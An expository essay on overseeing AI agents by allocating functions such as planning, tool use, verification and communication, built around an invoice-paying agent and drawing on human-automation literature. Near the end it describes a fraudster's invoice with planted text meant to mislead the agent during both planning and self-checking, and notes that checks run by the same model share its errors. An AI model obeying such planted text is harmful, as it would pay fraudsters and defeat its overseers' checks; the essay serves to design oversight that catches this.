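# Overseeing AI agents by function rather than by a single autonomy level

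## Two ways to describe what an AI agent is allowed to do

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on its surroundings. People who give agents work, such as writing software, researching a question on the web or keeping accounts, must decide how much of it a person will supervise. They can describe that decision with an autonomy level, a single rank on an ordered scale that describes the independence of the whole system. Alternatively, they can decide separately for each function, which is a distinguishable part of the task, such as planning it or checking the result. Engineers call this function allocation, and it assigns each function to the human, the machine or both. The result is an allocation profile, which lists how far the user has delegated each function.

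Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's stresses that a language model, the kind of AI that reads and produces text, directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions within an environment. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Lassiter and Bent point out, a program that merely calls a tool and one that independently pursues a long objective can both be called agents. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, but it becomes one when it is given a mailbox, a bank login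 and a standing job.

### One agent, described twice

Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, plans which to pay and when, pays them from the company's bank account, checks that the right sum went to the right supplier, and writes to suppliers when something looks wrong. An accounts clerk oversees the agent. Oversight means preventing, noticing and correcting an agent's errors. The clerk can prevent an error by refusing a payment, notice one by comparing the bank statement with the invoices, and correct one by asking for the money back. Other systems can also do part of this work, such as a bank rule that blocks transfers to unknown accounts.

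The company could describe its agent with a single autonomy level, "acts with approval". This is closest to the fourth of the five levels that Feng and colleagues define by the user's role, where the user is an approver. An agent at that level displays its plan but does not wait for comments on it. It turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone, such as when it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action.

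Approval of what, though? The clerk might approve every payment, or a weekly batch of forty, or only the large ones. The same company could write down an allocation profile instead:

| Function | What the agent does | How far the company delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: reading | Copies supplier, amount, due date and account number from each invoice | Fully; nobody reviews the copy |
| Planning | Decides which invoices to pay on which day | The agent proposes a weekly schedule and the clerk can change it |
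| Tool use: paying | Enters transfers at the bank | Every transfer waits for the clerk's approval |
| Verification | Compares the bank statement with the invoices | Fully; the agent checks its own payments |
| Communication | Writes to suppliers | Fully; messages go out without review |

Now suppose the agent misreads one digit of an account number. The approval screen shows the wrong number next to a familiar supplier and a plausible amount, and the clerk clicks yes. The agent has acted with approval, as the policy requires, but the money has gone to a stranger. The clerk's manager can see from the profile why nobody caught the error. No person checks what the agent read, and the only check after payment compares the bank statement with the same misread data. The manager can also see from the profile that the agent can promise a supplier early payment without anyone in the company knowing,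 a possibility the three-word policy doesn't cover.

A second company might use the same three words for a different arrangement, in which the clerk approves the weekly schedule, the agent then pays without asking again, and an outside bookkeeper reconciles the statement. Both companies would be describing their agents truthfully. The short description is still useful because a busy clerk will remember three words and may never open the table.

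### Four functions and where they overlap

Planning is choosing the steps toward a goal and their order. It is hard to separate from execution, because an agent that receives a finished plan still makes small choices while carrying it out. If the invoice agent is told to pay five invoices today, it chooses the order, which matters if the account runs out of money after the fourth. Feng and colleagues face the same difficulty at their lowest level, where the user does the long-term planning, and they do not specify where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins. A scheduled transfer is another borderline case, because it is a plan while it is only in the agent's notes and an action once the bank has accepted the instruction.

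An agent uses a tool when it calls software to fetch information or change something outside itself. Lassiter and Bent cite a description of tools as functions that let an agent pull information from an external source or push information to it. The difference between pulling and pushing matters a lot to an overseer, so the table has separate rows for reading invoices and paying them. An agent can add up an invoice inside the language model or send the figures to a calculator. Only the calculator counts as a tool, although the clerk cares only about the total.

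Verification means checking whether a plan, action or result is correct, as distinct from producing it. Test runs are hard to classify. A programming agent that runs its new code to see whether it works is verifying, but it is also using a tool, and the code may delete files while it runs. Similarly, the invoice agent could send one cent to a new account to find out whether the account exists. This could count as a check, which the company has fully delegated, or as a payment, which needs the clerk.

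Communication is passing information to people or other agents. Sending an email counts as communication because of its effect on the reader, and as tool use because the agent has to call a mail program. Permission to access the mailbox to read invoices therefore does not determine whether the agent may write to anyone. If the email asks a supplier to confirm a new account number, it also counts as verification.

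A profile with these overlaps can still be useful, but its author must decide which entry governs when two apply. The cautious choice is to follow the stricter entry, which means the one-cent transfer waits for the clerk.

### From Fitts's list to a ten-rung scale

Both ways of describing a machine's role are much older than AI agents. Rough versions of both appear in one chapter of *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The US Air Navigation Development Board paid for this study of human factors in air traffic control, which ten psychologists wrote and Paul Fitts edited. Fitts and his colleagues first sketched four possible degrees of human participation, from full automation down to control by people with better displays and computers. They then asked what men and machines each do better.

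Their answer became known as the Fitts list. Humans appeared better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general principle), and exercising judgment. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Fitts and colleagues qualified the list of human strengths by adding that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They were right to add this, since an agent that can read an invoice in any layout is already doing a kind of pattern perception that the list assigned to people.

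de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, spell out the literal reading of these eleven statements: automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the human operator. They also show that the 1951 group intended something looser, a set of general statements about the division of labour, and that the group recognised cost, training and the upkeep of human skills as further considerations.

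Fitts and colleagues recommended that, as a rule, machines should monitor men, which bears directly on an agent that acts with approval. They thought people were poor monitors, prone to boredom and inattention during long quiet stretches. Their precedent was the railway, which had long relied on people to keep traffic moving and mainly on automatic equipment to watch for collisions. That decision concerns one function, monitoring, and doesn't determine how automated the railway is as a whole.

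The best-known scale came a generation later and from under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their manipulators and sensors, and set out ten levels of automation between purely manual and purely automatic operation. Most later authors reproduce a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint. Six of its rungs, applied to the invoice agent, look like this:

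| Rung | Who does what | The invoice agent at this rung |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the human decides and acts | The clerk pays every invoice by hand |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative | The agent proposes a payment and the clerk makes it |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The agent pays after the clerk clicks yes |
| 6 | The human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | The agent pays at noon unless the clerk objects |
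| 7 | The computer acts, then necessarily informs the human | The agent pays and sends the clerk a report |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | The agent pays, and the clerk has no say |

"Acts with approval" is rung 5. The rungs differ in who decides, who acts and, near the top, whether the human hears about it. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) likewise observes that the levels describe a relationship of authority and give little information about which tasks the automation performs. The original table was more detailed. According to Johnson and colleagues, it ran to three pages and divided each level into elements such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. The list has no element for checking whether the action worked.

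The 1978 table also had a narrower purpose than its later fame suggests. Johnson and colleagues quote its title, which limits the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Approving one transfer might be such a step, but a month of paying suppliers involves hundreds of steps of several kinds, and the table did not provide for assigning one level to them all. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's remark that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

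A designer can apply the rungs separately to each part of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) took a step toward this by separating four classes of function, and Miller went down to individual subtasks. In his example, a supervisor sends an uncrewed aircraft to photograph a target. The automation needs approval to launch an aircraft, has full authority over the flight to the target, and may only make recommendations about the photograph. This is an allocation profile, although Miller doesn't use the term. He adds that authority also depends on the resources at stake, since a subordinate who can commit $5,000 alone has more autonomy than one who needs approval for anything over $100. A payments entry in the invoice agent's profile could include a similar limit.

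### Capability, permission and autonomy

People often confuse three properties when they argue about how autonomous an agent is. Capability is what the agent is able to do, and permission is what it is allowed to do. Autonomy is what it does without a person or, in the definition Feng and colleagues use, the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement. The invoice agent might be able to empty the company's account, be allowed to pay only genuine invoices, and have no autonomy in paying because the clerk approves every transfer.

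Office employees are often able to do a task but still need a signature first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this comparison to AI agents at ExxonMobil. They rate each system on two five-point scales, one for what it can do and one for how much autonomy the company allows it. One agent finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It rates a 4 for capability because, given that goal, it can locate a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. The company allows it only a 3 for autonomy because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data that depend on the same system. Conversely, Zheng and colleagues note that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly limited scope.

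Permission and autonomy are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day without supervision. It has high autonomy, though it can do very little. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user can do much more, with less autonomy. A company that wants to make its invoice agent safer can therefore either take away the bank login or leave it in place and require the clerk's approval.

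The ExxonMobil scale of allowed autonomy combines permission and autonomy in one number, which can lose information. At the third rank, an agent carries out multi-step work under supervision, and each of its actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. These safeguards may be nearly interchangeable for repairing sensor data, but they differ greatly for the invoice agent. A clerk who approves a transfer can stop it, while a company that relies on reversing it depends on the recipient to return the money. For their own system, Zheng and colleagues explain in prose that a supervisor approves consequential actions, monitors outcomes and can intervene or reverse them. Someone who had only the number 3 would not know which safeguard covered which action, and might not think to ask.

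## How function allocation theory divides the work

The ExxonMobil number loses information because it covers several functions at once. Keeping the functions separate requires deciding which ones to list and how far to automate each. Parasuraman and colleagues answered both questions in their 2000 model, which they offered as an objective basis for those decisions. Much of the later work on function allocation builds on or criticizes that model.

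### Four stages, each with its own level

The model sorts the work of any human-machine system into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The order is roughly that in which a person deals with a problem, and researchers therefore often call the classes stages of automation. Each stage has its own continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can sit at a different point on each. For the agent that pays a company's suppliers, the two ends of each continuum look like this:

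| Stage | Manual end | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The clerk opens every email and saves the invoices | The agent collects invoices from the mailbox and drops those it classes as duplicates |
| Analysing information | The clerk compares each invoice with the order | The agent matches invoices to orders and forecasts the bank balance |
| Choosing an action | The clerk decides what to pay and when | The agent sets the payment schedule |
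| Carrying out the action | The clerk types the transfer | The agent enters the transfer at the bank |

A company might fully automate the first two stages, let the agent propose a schedule for the clerk to amend, and leave the typing to the clerk. The ten-rung scale from 1978 fits best in the third stage. A rung such as "acts with approval" therefore does not cover how the agent got the data behind the choice, which is where the misread account number came from.

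Setting a separate level for each stage gives the designer many more options. With three settings per stage (manual, shared and automatic), the four stages allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 allocations, while a single scale with three settings allows three. The designer therefore needs a way to choose among the 81.

### Testing a proposed allocation

In Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure, the designer picks the stages to automate and a level for each, then works out how this would affect the person working with the automation. These effects are the primary criteria, and the most important are workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the proposal does badly on them, the designer changes a level and tests again. Only a proposal that passes is judged on the secondary criteria, which include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision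 or action would be.

Automation meant to reduce workload can also move work to a worse time. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, warns against systems that add work when people are busiest and remove it when they already have little to do. An invoice agent that saves its approval requests for the last afternoon of the month would add work at the clerk's busiest time, even if it halved the clerk's total hours.

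Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. A clerk who sees only finished payment proposals may not know that a supplier has asked for its money twice and is about to stop delivering. Complacency is the habit of checking less carefully because the automation is usually right. If the agent misreads one account number in a thousand and handles 500 invoices a month, the clerk would see a wrong number only about once every two months, and would probably check the thousandth invoice less closely than the first.

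Skill loss takes longer to appear, so a short trial will probably miss it. *The generative paradox* (2026) proposes treating the capability people gain or keep under today's allocation as one of its outcomes. On that view, the company should ask whether its clerk could still match invoices to orders if the agent stopped working next year.

The order of the criteria matters. An agent that gets 999 payments in 1,000 right might easily pass a reliability test, yet the company could still reject the arrangement because the clerk no longer catches the one that is wrong. The cost criterion then distinguishes between functions with the same error rate. The company can delegate acknowledgements to suppliers much further than transfers, because a badly worded acknowledgement requires only an apology, while a transfer to a stranger may cost the company the whole sum.

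The procedure is only partly an objective basis for deciding what to automate. It lists the criteria but not how to weigh them against each other, and some conflict, because a more reliable agent gives the clerk more reason to be complacent. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) criticizes taxonomies of automation as largely descriptive and says they did not tell designers how or why to allocate a given task. The 2000 procedure does better, since it specifies what to examine and in what order. Still, two competent designers could apply it to the same invoice agent and settle on different profiles, because one thought saving an hour of the clerk's time was worth a little lost awareness and the other didn't. Experiments on the effects of automating each stage can narrow that disagreement, but they can't determine how much the clerk's hour is worth.

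### Where an AI agent fits the stages badly

A programming agent shows the mapping more clearly than the invoice agent because it does many things in a row. Suppose a company asks it to find out why the payroll software underpays some staff by a cent.

1. The agent reads the complaint and searches the code for the lines that calculate pay. This is acquiring information.
2. It compares the code with the complaint and concludes that the software rounds too early. This is analysis.
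3. It chooses to change one formula and leave the database alone. This is choosing an action, and it is where most of what people call planning belongs.
4. It edits the file, which is carrying out the action.
5. It runs the company's tests. The run is an action, but its purpose is to acquire information, and when two tests fail the agent starts again from the top.

After thirty rounds of this, a single level for "choosing an action" has to cover both choosing which file to open and choosing to rewrite a table of salaries. The stages also contain smaller versions of one another. To acquire information, the agent must choose a search term and run the search, and a poor term in round two can determine what it edits in round twenty.

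The four-stage model has no separate stage for verification. Checking a result means acquiring and analysing information about it, so it falls under the same stages as the agent's other reading and analysis. A profile with the entry "analysis: automatic" therefore does not show whether anyone checks the agent's work. Communication is also split between stages, because asking the user a question counts as acquiring information and sending a progress report counts as an action. Neither entry records who needs to be told what.

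Parasuraman and colleagues call their four items classes of functions, which need not be steps that happen once and in order. A designer can therefore apply the model separately to opening files and to changing the salary table. Verification can have its own set of four levels too. For a payment, someone has to obtain the bank statement, compare it with the invoices, decide whether a discrepancy matters and get the money back. The agent could do the first two, an outside bookkeeper the third and the clerk the fourth. This is more informative than one entry for verification, but it takes more work, because five functions with four stages each make twenty entries that someone has to keep up to date.

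### Does automating one function leave the others alone?

Some critics think that no refinement of the Fitts list will help. Dekker and Woods made the best-known case in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title uses the list's nickname ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation changes the work left to people, who take on new tasks, such as setting up the machine and interpreting what it does, and change their habits around it. A list of human functions drawn up beforehand therefore no longer matches the job. Function allocation, they said, wrongly assumes that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so that a designer can give a function to whichever is better at it and expect the rest of the work to stay the same. They advised developers to ask how automated systems could become good team players, rather than who does what.

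Johnson and colleagues (2011) call the mistaken assumption the substitution myth. Bainbridge had already raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that it was meant to remove. Designers usually left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job and the part operators practice least.

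*Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) describes a pilot who flies with the control column while an automatic throttle manages the engines. Pitch and speed affect each other, so the pilot has to correct the pitch when the throttle changes the speed, even though the two tasks are assigned separately.

The coupling in an office is harder to see. A clerk who typed account numbers by hand might have noticed when a familiar supplier's number began with another country's code. The company had never listed this check in its table of functions, and lost it when the agent took over the typing. The clerk also gained work that wasn't in the table, such as answering the agent's questions and correcting its list of suppliers.

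This objection rules out the version of function allocation that assigns each function once, from a table of strengths, but Parasuraman and colleagues were not defending that version. They start from the premise that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination, which is why their procedure considers the effects on people first. The FAA standard turns the same premise into rules. Designers must evaluate how new automation interacts with other tools, functions and user tasks, and test it with the complete system, both when it works normally and when it fails. A company that followed these rules would let the clerk work with the agent for a few weeks, feed the agent some misread invoices, switch it off for a day, and then rewrite the profile.

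There is also a practical reply to Dekker and Woods, which is that somebody has to decide whether the software gets the bank password. "Make the agent a good team player" is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer that question, and a company that doesn't ask who does what will end up with the software's default settings. The part of their objection that still stands is that the designer can't foresee all the work that automation will create or remove, so the first profile for any agent will be missing some rows.

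### Designing for interdependence

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to describe what good teamwork with a machine would require. They work on robots and think designers who start by dividing a task will miss what matters most about doing it together. In their 2011 article, they had already criticized the four-stage model for separating kinds of activity and ignoring how they depend on each other.

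Their definitions start with capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies in joint work. A dependency is hard if the work cannot go ahead unless it is met, and soft if meeting it only offers a chance to do the work better. The invoice agent can't pay anyone without access to the bank, so that dependency is hard. It can pay without hearing that a supplier is about to change banks, but a warning from the clerk would prevent a lot of trouble, so that dependency is soft. Allocation profiles tend to record hard dependencies and leave out soft ones. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues suggested that support for soft interdependence is what separates great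 teams from good ones, though they presented this as an observation and did not test it.

Meeting one dependency can also create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog meets the need for navigation, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The same thing happens with the invoice agent. The clerk has no time to read 500 invoices, so the agent reads them. The clerk then needs to know which readings are doubtful. To mark those, the agent needs a current list of supplier accounts, and only the clerk knows about recent changes.

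Coactive design deals with such chains through three requirements. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's situation and work. The clerk has this if the screen shows that the agent dropped three invoices as duplicates. Predictability means each can rely on the other's behaviour when planning its own, as the clerk can if payments always go out at noon. Directability means each can influence what the other does. The clerk has this if they can hold one supplier's payments without switching off the agent.

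There is little evidence for the method. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with their own results from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks. The competition compared whole entries, and teams differ in programming skill as well as method, so a good result can't show how much the method contributed. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless regard the competition as an excellent evaluation of different approaches to design.

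The approach is also less of a rival to function allocation than it first appears. When Johnson and colleagues demonstrated an interdependence analysis in 2011, they began with a list of functions, noted which party performed each one, and then added what that party needed from the other. Three of their rows, applied to the invoice agent, come out as follows:

| Function | Performed by | Needed from the other party |
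|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Clerk | An action to approve, the reasoning behind it and the agent's confidence in it |
| Starting the action | Agent | Approval, and any constraints on how to carry it out |
| Reporting | Agent | What to report, when, to whom and how |

This is an allocation profile with an extra column, which explains the failed approval better than the original profile did. The clerk who approved the wrong account number saw the proposed action, but not the reasoning behind it or any sign that the agent had trouble reading the digit.

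The interdependence argument is harder for a defender to answer where it concerns the stages themselves. Johnson and colleagues ask whether fetching options is a lesser function than selecting one. If the party that fetches the options can filter them, and the other party has no independent way to learn what they were, the first party holds much of the power. An agent that drops "duplicate" invoices before the clerk sees the schedule has made some of the clerk's decisions, even though the profile assigns them all to the clerk. Setting a separate level for each stage is therefore safe only where the human can check what the previous stage filtered out, for instance by opening the list of dropped invoices.

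### Five requirements for any allocation

Feigh and Pritchett take a position between the two camps. They keep function allocation but give up the search for the best one, because no allocation suits every kind of operation. They ask what any acceptable allocation has to satisfy. Central to their answer is a distinction between taskwork, which serves the goal directly, and teamwork, which is the coordinating that people and machines must do because someone divided the taskwork between them. Each division of the same taskwork creates its own teamwork. Their five requirements, with illustrations from the invoice agent, are these:

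1. **Each party can do each function it receives.** Designers often break this rule by automating whatever the technology permits and leaving the rest to people. The leftovers typically include watching the machine, which people do badly, as Fitts and colleagues had warned in 1951.
2. **Each party can do its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.** Average workload can hide a spike. A clerk with an easy month may still face forty approvals, a rejected bank file and an angry supplier within the same hour. The set should also make sense as a job, with functions that draw on the same knowledge.
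3. **The coordination stays reasonable.** Clumsy automation interrupts people at the wrong moment, because it has no sense of whether they are busy. An agent that asks twelve separate questions a day may cost more attention than the payments did.
4. **The allocation fits the way the work unfolds.** Functions may be coupled, as pitch and speed are, and people need some freedom to change their approach when something unexpected happens. A rigid sequence of approvals can push them into workarounds, such as a clerk who approves everything first and reads it later.
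5. **Somebody chose the allocation deliberately.** Feigh and Pritchett want this to happen early, before anyone builds the technology and the interfaces, because it is expensive to redesign them afterwards.

Any manager of people would be familiar with the first two requirements. A simple profile most often fails the third, because none of its rows covers teamwork. The third requirement also answers part of Dekker and Woods's objection, since it makes the designer count the new work that an allocation creates.

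These requirements come from a critical review of the literature and of problems in real operations, much of it from aviation. They address known ways to fail, but meeting all five doesn't guarantee success. They are at least partly measurable. *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, a companion paper, develops metrics for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Researchers can calculate these metrics from computer models, realistic simulations with people, or actual operations.

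The fifth requirement makes the designer choose an allocation early, but Feigh and Pritchett also find that many problems appear only in detailed simulation or in use. This is a serious dilemma for a cockpit, and they recommend simulation to address it. A company with an invoice agent is better placed because it can change a permission in minutes. It can start with a cautious profile and correct it after a month, as long as someone is responsible for checking how the profile is working.

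### Authority without responsibility

Allocation tables usually record who performs a function. Feigh and Pritchett call this authority and distinguish it from responsibility, which belongs to whoever must answer to the organisation and the law for the outcome. Managers normally consider both when a team consists of people, but they tend to consider only authority when one member is a machine, so responsibility stays with a human by default. Feigh and Pritchett call the result a "responsibility-authority double-bind", a term from earlier work by Woods.

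Sometimes a human is responsible for a function that a machine performs. If the human can't judge whether the machine is right, they can only decide how far to trust it, and without good evidence people trust too much or too little. When that trust turns out to be wrong, investigators record a human error, although the allocation of the work caused it.

The mismatch also creates unlisted work. If the clerk will be blamed when the invoice agent promises a supplier early payment, the clerk has an unwritten duty to read the messages that the profile lists as unreviewed. The profile includes no time for this, and the clerk won't read them on a busy day.

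A function-by-function description has a clear advantage over a single autonomy level here, because it can expose the mismatch. The company can add a column for who answers for each function and look for rows where that person differs from whoever performs it. After finding a mismatch, the company must still take the function back, give the clerk the means to oversee it, or accept responsibility at a higher level for errors the clerk could not have caught.

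*The generative paradox* distinguishes three means of intervening that people tend to conflate: competence, formal authority and practical opportunity. A person may be able to detect an error but lack permission to override the system, or have the authority but lack the competence to use it. A person with both may still have no opportunity to act, for instance because the payment goes out at noon and the clerk starts at one. The paper also represents responsibility as a profile that changes over time, with entries for framing the problem, initiating, selecting, executing, justifying, monitoring, and the authority to override and recover. This is much more informative than "the clerk is accountable", but allocation tables grow quickly when designers accept every criticism of them.

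### Critics that cannot stop the work

The gap between doing a job and having the right to decide also exists inside AI systems. Many developers now build an agent as a small team of language model copies, each with a role such as planner, coder or critic. This looks like function allocation, but Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that such labels describe expected functions and may leave decision rights unspecified. For example, a critic may find a problem but have no authority to stop the workflow.

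In an invoice system of this kind, the critic might log "account number differs from last month" while the payer sends the money. The system diagram has a box for verification, but the check changes nothing because neither the payer nor the clerk has to respond to it.

Zheng, Pan and Lan propose 9A, a framework of nine concepts for scientific work by people and AI together. Three of the concepts describe how a team is organised: the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority over its consequential decisions. Three more concern coordination during the work, and the last three concern evaluation. Authority is assigned by action, so the rights to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign and escalate can each belong to a different actor.

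The mapping has been applied to existing research systems. In Co-Scientist, specialised AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, but a human scientist selects which ones go on to experimental validation. In AutoResearchClaw, AI agents may move between project stages on their own, except at designated checkpoints, where a human researcher controls whether the work proceeds. Describing both systems only as AI agents generating ideas under human supervision would miss this difference.

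Zheng, Pan and Lan hold that a formal right to approve has substance only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the checkpoint may become a formality, and the person may take the blame for outcomes they could not control. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. This weakens one of the remedies from the interdependence table. Showing the agent's reasoning and confidence on the approval screen gives the clerk more to read but may not help them catch more errors.

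Function allocation can easily accommodate the point about role labels if each row states what its holder may decide as well as what its holder does. For example, a row might read "The critic compares account numbers and may block a transfer until the clerk clears it," which specifies more than the job title "critic" does. The 9A framework is a form of function allocation that spells out authority in full. It remains conceptual, and nobody has tested its proposed relationships in real scientific settings. Zheng, Pan and Lan also warn that sharing information, reviewing and keeping records take computing and human time, so elaborate arrangements may not be worthwhile for small, low-risk tasks whose results are easy to check.

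### One model in every role

Function allocation theory developed around machines whose parts differed from one another. A radar, a program that predicts collisions and an autopilot usually fail for different reasons. The FAA standard relies on this difference when it calls for users to be able to tell whether a failure came from the way someone set up the automation or from inaccurate data. It adds that checking for errors may require independent equipment or procedures.

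In many AI agents, a single language model does the work in all four rows of the profile. It reads the invoice, plans the payment, calls the bank and checks the result. An error can pass from one row to the next in at least three ways.

It can travel in the data, as the misread digit did when the agent checked the payment against its own notes.

An error can come from what the model learned in training. If the model wrongly treats "30 days net" as thirty working days, it will schedule the payment late and probably find nothing wrong when it reviews the schedule. A fresh copy of the same model, without the notes, is likely to make the same mistake.

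It can also come from outside. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice containing the sentence "our new account has already passed your verification". Text like this may mislead the model both when it plans the payment and when it checks, because it reads the same invoice both times.

In each case, the second check removes less risk than its error rate would suggest. This is a more basic problem for function allocation than the missing stage for verification, because the method treats each separate row as a separate chance to catch a mistake. Feigh and Pritchett's requirements also depend on the number of team members, which is now harder to count because five role names may refer to five actors or to one model that the developer has prompted in five ways.

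How serious the problem is in practice is an empirical question. Zheng, Pan and Lan describe a useful way to test whether an independent critic improves quality. A researcher runs the system with and without the critic, using the same model and a similar total amount of computing in both runs, including what the critic uses. This separates the benefit of criticism from the benefit of computing for longer. It wouldn't show how many errors the critic shares with the system it criticises. To measure that, the researcher would need another version that replaces the critic with a different model or a non-AI check.

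They also suggest giving a critic only the claim, its supporting evidence and the methods needed to assess it, without the original researcher's full interpretation, so that the critic is freer to find another explanation. The invoice agent's checker would see the original invoice and the payment but not the notes. This would help catch the misread digit, provided the checker reads it correctly. It would help little with the thirty working days, and not at all with the fraudster's sentence, because that sentence is in the invoice itself.

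A defender of function allocation can accept all of this and still keep the method, since the theory never required a different machine for each function. The profile should record what performs each check and what information the check relies on, so that a reader can see when the same model is producing and checking work from the same notes. The company can then move that check elsewhere without changing the rest of the agent. For example, the bank might compare the account holder's name with the supplier's. For large sums, the clerk could phone the supplier on a number the company already had and ask for the account number, which would expose both the misread digit and the fraudster's invoice.

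## What reviews of autonomy levels found wrong with them, and what levels do well

A full allocation profile for an agent that pays invoices is a long document, whereas a single autonomy level fits in a sentence. Engineers of drones, cars and now AI agents have all tried using a single level instead, and some have described the problems this caused.

### A military review that rejected levels

One of the bluntest criticisms of autonomy levels came from a task force that wanted more autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reports the findings of this task force, which advised the US Secretary of Defense on drones and other uncrewed vehicles. It thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing and route planning. It also reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the Department of Defense had paid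 for, and told the department to stop using levels. The two chairs worded this advice as "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" in their slides presenting the findings, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012).

The task force called levels counter-productive mainly because they direct attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. The military services had turned levels into development roadmaps, in which each milestone was a set of functions the computer needed for the next level. Engineers with such a target add functions to the vehicle and tend to neglect the screens and tools that let an operator confirm that it is still doing what the mission requires. According to the task force, this produced brittle designs, which work well only in the expected conditions, and the services then needed extra people to make up for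 the shortcomings. A company that wants its invoice agent to go "from level 3 to level 4 by June" could make the same mistake by working to remove the clerk's approval click and neglecting what the approval screen shows.

Most of the roadmaps relied on popular versions of Sheridan's scale. The task force pointed out that Sheridan had meant the scale as a vocabulary for describing the state of the interaction at a given moment in a mission. Readers had instead assumed that a vehicle operates at one level, that the levels are separate steps, and that each level is harder to build than the one below.

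A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and each can have its own division of work between human and computer, so a single level may not describe the whole vehicle. A drone might hold its course automatically while an operator points the camera by hand. The task force concluded that a system can be at more than one level at the same moment, and that its levels can change during the mission. The invoice agent is at more than one level every morning, when it reads the mail without review while a payment waits for the clerk.

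The task force also thought that levels add to fears of uncontrolled machines, because the highest level suggests a system that no human controls. In its view, no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

Some of these criticisms are better supported than others. The task force did not compare projects that used levels with projects that didn't, and it blamed much of the extra staffing on the rush to get drones into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them. We therefore can't tell from its report how much harm the levels did. But anyone can confirm that a drone can operate at several levels at once by listing what it is doing at a given moment and who controls each task.

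### Who, when and at what price

The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework in which designers look at a system in three ways. They start with the cognitive functions needed at each rank. Pilots and sensor operators need to move the vehicle, point its sensors and monitor its condition. Section leaders plan missions and coordinate several vehicles, while the mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. Designers decide whether a human, a computer or both will perform each function. In a company, the clerk handles individual payments and the finance manager handles the cash plan. A level that describes only the clerk's dealings with the agent would not show that the manager has started to rely on the agent's forecasts.

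Designers then look at the phases of a mission. Before takeoff, software can plan the route and people can set limits on what the vehicle may decide. During the flight, the software can follow the route and watch for signs that the plan is out of date, and at the end it can land the vehicle and sort the data. The division of work can change between phases. A company might let its agent pay small invoices on its own, except on the last two days of the month, when the accountants close the books.

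The framework ends with a list of five trade-offs. More autonomy can improve one side of each and worsen the other, even if nobody chose that outcome.

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | An example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness: optimal results or resilience | The system becomes brittle | It handles standard invoices perfectly and pays a credit note as if it were a bill |
| Plans: efficiency or thoroughness | The system stays with the wrong plan | It keeps to Monday's schedule after a supplier has gone bankrupt |
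| Impact: centralised or distributed action | Coordination becomes expensive | Three branch offices each run an agent, and staff must settle which one pays a shared bill |
| Perspectives: local or global view | People have too much data and decide slowly | The clerk sees 500 invoices but not that cash is running out |
| Responsibility: short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | It pays early to earn a discount and leaves too little for wages |

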